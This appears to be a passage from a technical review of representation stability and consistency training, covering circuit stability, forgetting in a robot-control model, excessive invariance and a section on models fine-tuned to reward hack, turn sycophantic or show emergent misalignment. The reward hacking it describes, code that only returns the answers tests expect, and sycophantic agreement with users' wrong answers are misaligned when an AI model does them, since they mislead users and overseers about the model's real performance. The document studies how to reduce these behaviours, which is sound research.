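The model averages also depend heavily on how they are calculated. When the raw residual stream was used without the linear map, the ranking of individual items correlated at 0.82 with the original, but the ranking of models correlated at only 0.47. Omitting the division by the typical distance between items gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.23. Researchers using slightly different definitions could therefore agree reasonably well on which questions are stable but disagree about which models are.

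Within each family, stability and accuracy tend to rise together. The four correlations average 0.65, and random orderings would produce an average that high only about 1.3% of the time. Family is a confounder that hides a relationship here, whereas in-distribution accuracy can create a spurious one. But much of the pattern comes from the smallest model in each family, which is always the least stable and the least accurate. In the two families with a 32-billion-parameter model, that model was the most accurate but less stable than the next smaller one. Within a family, model size would probably predict accuracy better than LSS.

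### Using the same internal components

Another approach is to measure whether a model solves related problems in the same way. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, ranks the connections between a model's internal components by how much removing each one individually changes performance. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the rankings for different kinds of problem. Because it measures which parts of the network matter, it can be high even when two problems produce very different activations.

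Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B adding numbers of up to eight digits. The model relied on rather different connections when adding a long number to a short one than when adding a short number to a long one, although the order does not affect the sum. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 points. Between neighbouring types of problem, accuracy dropped sharply when the connections differed and changed more smoothly when they were similar.

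In phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, adding brackets to logical expressions whose only operator was "not" changed which connections mattered, and accuracy fell by 40%. The brackets don't alter the meaning of such expressions, so the model should have treated the versions with and without brackets alike. When expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The important connections changed for these expressions too, but accuracy held up. Sun concludes that more stability isn't always better. Judging whether stability is desirable requires knowing whether the correct procedure should stay the same. Similarly, Haris and colleagues' transformers had to become less stable to learn their task.

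In a third test, prompting two larger models to reason step by step raised both their circuit stability and their accuracy on questions about sports. Sun divided these questions into groups at random, so circuit stability here mostly reflects how much the estimated importance of connections varies between samples. Reasoning may also have changed stability and accuracy independently. The study used one model for addition and one for logic, so it illustrates well how stability can accompany generalisation, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

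### When the information survives but the readout fails

None of these measures show what the rest of the network does with the activations. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, studied this in Pi0, a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated arm. They trained it on ten tasks in sequence, mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. After each task, they tested the model on every task it had learned so far, both in familiar conditions and with changes such as a different camera angle, lighting or wording of the instructions.

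In familiar scenes it forgot almost nothing. The average change in its success rate after learning a task ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.6. In altered scenes, its success rate fell by 40, 48, 42 and 16 percentage points on the four sets, and often dropped to almost zero after one or two further tasks.

Ruiz and colleagues compared the model's representations of a task just after learning it with those at the end of training. In familiar scenes, the scores had changed little, and so had the representations in every part of the network. Measuring stability there would not have warned an engineer of the collapse. In altered scenes, the representations drifted somewhat more, especially in the part that produces movements.

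They then trained linear probes to predict the position of the robot's hand, or of the object it was handling, from the activations. Probes trained on familiar scenes did badly on altered ones. When they predicted the object's position from the combined picture and language activations, their median $R^2$ was −1.32, which is worse than always guessing the average position. New probes trained on altered scenes did much better in most cases, though usually not as well as the original probes did in familiar scenes.

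Suppose the object's position is in the first coordinate of the activation in familiar scenes and in the second after the lighting changes. The activation still contains the position, but a readout that uses the first coordinate gets the wrong number. A stability measure would detect this shift in the activation but couldn't distinguish it from one that doesn't affect the readout.

Ruiz and colleagues found that, in two of the sets, the combinations of task and training stage that kept some success were similar across all the kinds of scene change, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82. Task difficulty doesn't explain this similarity, because partial correlations controlling for success in familiar scenes were still 0.72 and 0.81.

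The study covers one model, one seed and one way of replaying old examples. Its drift measurements used recorded movements from different training stages for familiar and altered scenes, so the sizes of the two drifts are hard to compare. The probe results don't depend on that comparison, but they don't offer an easy remedy either. Training a new readout takes labelled examples from the altered scenes, and an engineer with those could measure accuracy directly.

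## When stable activations preserve the wrong feature or behaviour

A consistency penalty can make a network better or worse on new data, depending on what the perturbation changes. A classifier with a single activation is enough to show this. It takes in the shape $s$ of an animal and the background $g$ behind it, and computes

$$h = a s + b g$$

The label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the sign of $h$ is the classifier's prediction. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so $s = g = y$. Any weights with $a + b = 1$ then give $h = y$ and a task loss of zero.

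Suppose training adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to the shape and penalises the squared change in the activation, with weight $\lambda$. The activation changes by $a\varepsilon$, so the average penalty is $\lambda\sigma^2a^2$. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ removes the penalty without raising the task loss, but the classifier then uses only the background. It would misclassify every new photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If the noise is added to the background instead, the average penalty is $\lambda\sigma^2b^2$, training ends at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the classifier gets all of these new photographs right. Both classifiers have perfect training accuracy and a penalty of zero.

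Noise on every pixel may sound neutral, but it isn't. Suppose the animal fills $m$ pixels and the background $n$, and the classifier averages over each region. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sigma^2\left(\frac{a^2}{m} + \frac{b^2}{n}\right)$$

which is smallest, among weights that add up to 1, at $a = m/(m+n)$. With 100 pixels of animal and 900 of background, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.9. On the new photographs, $h = -0.8y$ and every answer is wrong. Here pixel noise favours whichever feature covers more of the picture.

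Exceptions in the training data help a good deal. If the background is the wrong one in a tenth of the training photographs, the labels themselves favour the shape. With a squared-error task loss and noise on the shape, the best weights are

$$a = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + \lambda\sigma^2}, \qquad b = \frac{0.8\,\lambda\sigma^2}{0.36 + \lambda\sigma^2}$$

The background outweighs the shape only if $\lambda\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.45. When there are no exceptions, even a very weak penalty decides which feature wins.

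### Excessive invariance

Ordinary training can also produce a network that ignores the feature it should use. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call networks excessively invariant when they ignore changes that should alter their answers. They studied this with an image classifier that runs backwards as well as forwards. Its final vector has as many coordinates as the input image, but only a few of these, one per class, determine the answer.

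Researchers combined the coordinates a classifier uses to choose a class, taken from one picture, with the coordinates it ignores, taken from another, then ran the network backwards to produce the corresponding picture. The result looked like the second picture, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A search using gradients found pictures with nearly the same property for ResNet-152, a standard image network.

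"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" argues that the usual classification loss gives a network no reason to use every relevant feature once some of them predict the label. In one test, each handwritten digit in the training set had an added pixel whose position gave away the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but its error rate was 73.8% on pictures without the pixel. In another test, the background texture gave away the class in training, and the error rate was 87.8% when textures were paired with digits at random.

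As a remedy, they added loss terms that discourage the network from leaving information about the class in the ignored coordinates. In the invertible network, this cut the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. (The larger improvements that they highlight compare this network with the ResNet, so they include the effect of a different architecture.)

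Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied digit classifiers designed to keep the same answer under any sufficiently small change to the image. They altered digits until they looked like other digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The altered digits that people gave a new label had about 26 pixels changed on average. On these digits, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust classifiers agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

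One classifier was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on test images even if an attacker changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It agreed with people only 12% of the time on 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand within that limit. The proof is correct for the original labels, but people saw a different digit in most of the altered images.

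Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a model much like the cow and camel example. The true feature is ±1/2, and a spurious feature, which nearly always agrees with it in the training data, is ±1. Changing each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the true feature but not of the spurious one, which keeps its sign only because it is larger. A classifier trained to withstand such changes must therefore rely on the spurious feature. Randomising the spurious feature during training would prevent this. Small random rotations and shifts of the real digits had a similar but weaker effect. They increased agreement with people, but classifiers trained against large disturbances still did worse than an undefended one.

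These experiments concern the classifiers' answers rather than their hidden activations, and the classifiers weren't trained with a layer-wise penalty. Tramèr and colleagues point out that excessive invariance in a network's answers implies nothing about its earlier layers. The results are still a reason to avoid too large a perturbation, whatever part of the network the training acts on.

Invariance training can make networks less sensitive to changes that affect the correct answer, and an evaluation can miss this. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trains networks to ignore additions to a graph that leave the correct answer unchanged, then tests them on 1,000 pairs in which an addition does change the answer. Depending on the model and seed, only the ordinarily trained network responded to the addition in 179 to 354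 pairs, and only the invariance-trained network did in 6 to 16. An evaluation that used answer-changing edits inside the original graph instead would have suggested that training improved invariance without reducing sensitivity.

### Consistency training on models that misbehave

Language models can learn bad behaviours as well as spurious features. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. One was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. Another was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice, behaves harmfully on unrelated questions. For spurious correlations, the models learned to rate restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience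 as positive. For sycophancy, they learned to confirm a user's wrong answer to a question about greatest common divisors.

The table gives the average change in each behaviour in percentage points, with 20 runs per method. The starting rates are averages across the whole study, so they only approximate where the ACT and BCT runs began.

| Behaviour | Starting rate | Change with ACT | Runs where ACT reduced it | Change with BCT | Runs where BCT reduced it |
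|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | 20 | −48.5 | 19 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | 19 | −17.5 | 19 |
| Spurious correlations | 40.3% | +9.5 | 6 | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | 2 | +10.0 | 7 |

ACT nearly eliminated emergent misalignment but left the sycophantic models agreeing almost all the time. Its effect on spurious correlations was not statistically significant, nor were BCT's effects in the last two rows. The runs reuse a few base models with five seeds each, so they are less independent than the significance tests assume.

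Lost ability could explain some of these changes. The models averaged 28% on MMLU after ACT and 26% after BCT, where guessing would score 25%. A model that can no longer program can't cheat convincingly on programming tasks, and one that can no longer calculate a greatest common divisor can't correct a user who gets it wrong. However, how much ability the models lost through training is uncertain, because the paper's figures conflict. Two of its tables cover the same 482 runs of the other methods, but one implies an average MMLU score of about 52% and the other about 33%.

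The training set-up may have contributed to any damage. Irpan and colleagues use a frozen target, which guards against collapse. Africa and Mani's description suggests that they instead recomputed the clean activations with the current model at every step. Because ACT has no task loss, nothing would then stop both sets of activations from drifting together.

### Brittle and coherent behaviours

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviours and strengthens coherent ones. They consider reward hacking brittle because it takes many forms, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the test cases, so a model may use a different trick when the prompt changes. Sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise, so they stay similar when the prompt changes, and training reinforces them.

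As evidence, they compared the answers that the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the explanation, but the comparison measures disagreement between two models, whereas the explanation is about how one model responds to a perturbation. The comparison also covers only two behaviours, which differ in many other ways.

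Results from larger models complicate the account. In 70B models, five of the other consistency methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Without a measure of coherence taken before training, almost any outcome could fit this explanation.

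None of their ablations, which vary one part of the procedure at a time, tested ACT. They cover label-generation methods, in which a model writes answers, a rule may select or revise them, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model on the results. BCT appears in only one comparison.

The most informative ablation fine-tuned models on their own answers, generated by taking the most probable token at each step, without selecting among candidate answers. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. The five main label-generation methods, most of which select among answers, raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-written answers suppresses brittle behaviour, while selection and refinement contribute to sycophancy. ACT doesn't train on written answers or select among them, so neither mechanism explains its much larger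 effects.

### The behaviour that training copies

A simpler account starts from what the model does on the clean prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share $c$ of clean prompts and a share $q$ of altered ones. If training makes it treat each altered prompt exactly as the original model treated the clean one, the rate on altered prompts becomes $c$, a change of

$$c - q$$

Suppose a model misbehaves on 60% of altered prompts, and consistency training makes it behave on them as it does on clean prompts. If it misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts, training lowers its misbehaviour rate on altered prompts by 55 percentage points. If it misbehaves on 95% of clean prompts, training raises that rate by 35 points.

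Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume good behaviour on clean prompts and could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. They say they avoided this by keeping only prompts on which the model already behaved safely. Africa and Mani say their sycophancy results differ because this assumption didn't hold. Their models were already systematically sycophantic, so they often gave sycophantic answers to clean prompts too. ACT's failure here therefore doesn't contradict its success on ordinary Gemma models.

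This reply is reasonable, but it leaves a puzzle. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the altered prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14. The clean prompt gives the model nothing to agree with, so copying its behaviour there should reduce sycophancy. The models may have praised users even when there was no answer to praise, or they may no longer have been able to calculate reliably. Measuring $c$ and $q$ for each model before training would help distinguish these possibilities.

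Emergent misalignment may have fallen for a reason unrelated to brittleness. The harmful financial advice used to create those models followed prompts containing the sentence about willingness to take risks. The clean prompts lacked this sentence, so the models may have behaved better on them, and ACT would have trained the models to copy that better behaviour. The evaluation used different, open-ended questions, so the improvement must also have spread beyond the training prompts.

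Irpan and colleagues describe their jailbreak filter in detail but don't describe one for sycophancy. Gemma 2 2B answered only 61% of the clean test questions correctly, so if it did about as well on the training questions, many of its training targets were activations that led to wrong answers. Removing those pairs would require knowing the right answers, so the method would lose some of the advantage of not needing labels.

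### What to check before training

A developer should therefore run the original model on the clean prompts and judge the results separately for each behaviour that matters, because a model can refuse harmful requests reliably and still get facts wrong. The developer should also look for pairs where the model does better on the altered prompt, perhaps because the added text is useful information. Training on those pairs would make the model worse.

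The perturbation should change only what the model ought to ignore. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) divides the factors behind an input into causal ones, which determine the label, and non-causal ones, such as the background. It proves that if a model minimises the loss on the training domain and gives the same prediction for any two inputs with the same causal factors, it also minimises the loss on a new domain. The new domain may combine the factors differently, but its causal factors must all have occurred in training. In the cow and camel example, noise on the background preserves the causal factors, as the result requires, but noise on the shape changes them.

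The same work tested different alterations on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Ordinary training reached an out-of-distribution F1 score of 30.2%. Adding generically altered photographs to the training set raised this to 33.8%, and adding a consistency penalty between each photograph and its altered copy raised it to 36.4%. With alterations designed for the task, the score was 36.5% without the penalty and 41.2% with it. Switching from generic to task-specific alterations therefore helped about as much as adding the penalty.

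Even a well-chosen pair of images may share only some of their content. Pasting a giraffe onto a new background keeps the evidence for "giraffe" but can remove evidence for anything else in the original picture. The penalty in these experiments therefore compares only how much each feature contributes to the labelled class's score. A penalty on every activation would also push the network to ignore differences that matter for other classes.

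Invariance can also spread to changes that the developer didn't choose. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that training image classifiers to ignore rotation and shear also made them less sensitive to horizontal and vertical flips. Ignoring flips would be harmless for photographs of animals, but a model that reads text has to distinguish "b" from "d". Developers can detect such unwanted invariance by testing the model on changes that should alter its answer, including kinds absent from training. Irpan and colleagues similarly warn that a model that learns to ignore irrelevant text in prompts may also start to miss relevant details.

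The penalty's value does not reveal these problems, or even a complete failure to learn. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), the invariance penalty of one three-dimensional shape classifier fell almost to zero right away, while its validation accuracy stayed at chance for ten epochs. Gradually raising the penalty's weight over those epochs fixed the problem. Training on the altered shapes without the penalty also failed, so the penalty was not the only cause.
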